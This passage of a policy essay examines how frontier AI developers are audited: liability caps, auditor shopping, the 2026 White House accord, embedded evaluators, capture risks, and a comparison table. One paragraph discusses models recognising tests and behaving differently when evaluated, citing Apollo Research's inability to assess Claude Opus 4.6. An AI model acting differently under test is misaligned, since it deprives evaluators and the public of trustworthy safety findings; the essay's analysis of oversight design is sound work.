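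Some protection is justified because a small assessor can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and few insurers would cover one. Without a limit on liability, there might be no IVOs. The bill rightly doesn't extend the immunity to developers, who keep a strong reason to look for dangers themselves. A cap on damages, perhaps at several years of an IVO's fees, would let assessors stay in business and still make carelessness expensive. An assessor can survive some liability, as TÜV Rheinland has through years of claims over PIP's implants.

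The bill bars the developer from making the annual auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. This prevents the most blatant shading of findings, much as the 2008 agreement on up-front fees did for credit ratings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one the next year. It doesn't have to disclose which auditors it approached, so it can also shop around for a favorable one. The bill doesn't repeat the fee rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the department's regulations.

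The department could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, which could work like the re-checks in Gujarat. The bill has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposed federal clearinghouse would also assign auditors.

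### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on frontier AI safety with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to Lau and colleagues, each company promised to maintain internal controls, set up teams to oversee them, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee review what the auditors find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, but it leaves room for later legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

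A committee of this kind could still help by taking the choice of auditors away from the people who set an AI company's release dates. Congress made a similar change after Enron, when it moved the job of hiring auditors from managers to committees of independent directors, who have less to lose from a bad report. The AI committee's members would still serve the company, though, and no law would require the company to follow their advice.

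Breaking the accord carries no penalty of its own. A company that falsely tells customers it follows the accord might face a claim for misleading them. The Federal Trade Commission, which would bring such a case, has already sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Since *Slaughter*, however, the President can dismiss the commissioners.

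The government also has a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, but it has kept the rules confidential. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the President to publish them. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing who makes the determination or what follows from it.

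### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman matched the promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitment. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

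An embedded evaluator can learn things that a visiting auditor wouldn't know to ask about, such as an abandoned test or a worried message from an engineer. At Boeing, an outsider with this kind of access might have heard about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond. Embedded evaluators can also examine models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. But embedding mainly improves the evidence. Unless a contract or law gives evaluators more power, the company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the evaluators' influence depends on whether they can disagree publicly.

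Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait requires less judgement than a finding that a model is dangerous, though someone must still decide whether a model is "much stronger".

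David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford, as the large textile companies may have gained from the cotton dust rule. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, Sacks would have to show that the rules would move policy away from the public interest, and a company's support for them doesn't show that. Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, would weaken the objection.

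### Can outsiders do the job?

Critics doubt that outside assessors will see enough. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to access any unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and would require it to report any serious limit on that access. This right is broad, but an assessor can't request a document it doesn't know exists. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verifiers are truly independent. Germer was writing in *Accounting Today*, a trade publication for accountants, who could sell the extra work. But Germer is right about records, as the gaps in NISA's files showed.

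Readers of a published report will see even less, because a developer could remove trade secrets, security details and descriptions of its safeguards. It would have to justify each kind of redaction, and officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any that seemed excessive. The larger gap is that nobody has to tell the public if an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The IVO must tell only the department and the developer, within seven days.

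Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook, which Kwak described as cultural capture. They may also hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators is a partial remedy. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear plant and generally moves them after seven years at most. AI companies change so fast that one or two years might be a better limit. Each rotation would lose some knowledge, so companies could replace half a team at a time.

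Staff will be scarce under any of these schemes, because the specialist workforce is small and developers can pay more than assessors can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a plan that OpenAI published in 2026, which it finds much more detailed about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement or the institutions that would do the assessing. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins no sooner than a year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if the department licensed none.

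Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, hopes the bill will create a competitive market of verifiers. More firms would ease the shortage. But Bolton and colleagues found in their model of credit ratings that competition can inflate results when clients choose their own assessors. A larger market therefore makes it more important that someone other than the client assigns the assessor.

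Another objection is that many specialist evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put much of its money into reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its members have worked at the leading developers, particularly Anthropic. Evaluators from this background may give catastrophic risk more weight than the public does, and so raise false alarms. They may also trust a company run by people they know and be harder on its competitors. But the movement's funding helped create much of the field, so excluding everyone connected with the movement would leave few experts. It would be more practical to require evaluators to disclose their funders and close relationships, and to include people from other backgrounds, such as nuclear safety or banking supervision, on every team.

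The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Anthropic no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's responses had so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without much more work. Independence alone won't solve this problem, because independent assessors face it as much as developers do.

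Europe responded to Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing cars on the road, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor how models behave in real use. Developers hold the usage records, and users' privacy limits who can read them, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings for signs that it recognises a test. Until such methods are reliable, an honest assessor will sometimes have to report that it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The rule should specify what happens in that case, because otherwise the developer will decide.

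### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Developer's bias towards a miss | Over-caution | Capture | Shading and shopping | Override | Less care by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework alone | Strong when action is expensive | Unlikely | No outside decider to capture | Developer picks any testers | Developer can rewrite the rule | Unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | Somewhat weaker, because of publication | Unlikely | State enforces but doesn't decide | Developer picks any testers | Developer can rewrite the rule, but in public | Unlikely |
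| EU Code of Practice | Weaker, if the Commission is willing to step in | Possible | Possible at the Commission | Developer usually picks evaluators | Commission can choose not to act | Unlikely |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Little change, since the developer sets the thresholds | Unlikely | Auditor depends on its client | Fee rule limits shading, but shopping remains | Findings don't bind | Possible, if passing becomes the goal |
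| FRONTIER Act: IVO and secretary | Weaker, but developer still decides on release | Likely for small flaws | IVO has few clients; secretary is political | Both possible | Secretary can decline without giving reasons | Limited, since developer stays liable |
| White House accord | Little change | Unlikely | Committee serves the company | Both possible | No legal penalty | Possible |
| Embedded evaluators | Weaker, since evidence is harder to hide | Possible | Serious risk from daily contact | Possible, if developer picks them | Company can ignore them | Possible, if staff leave safety to them |
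| Amodei's November proposals | Weaker, if government can block training | Possible | Large developers may shape the rules | Depends on who assigns evaluators | Government can choose not to act | Depends on liability |
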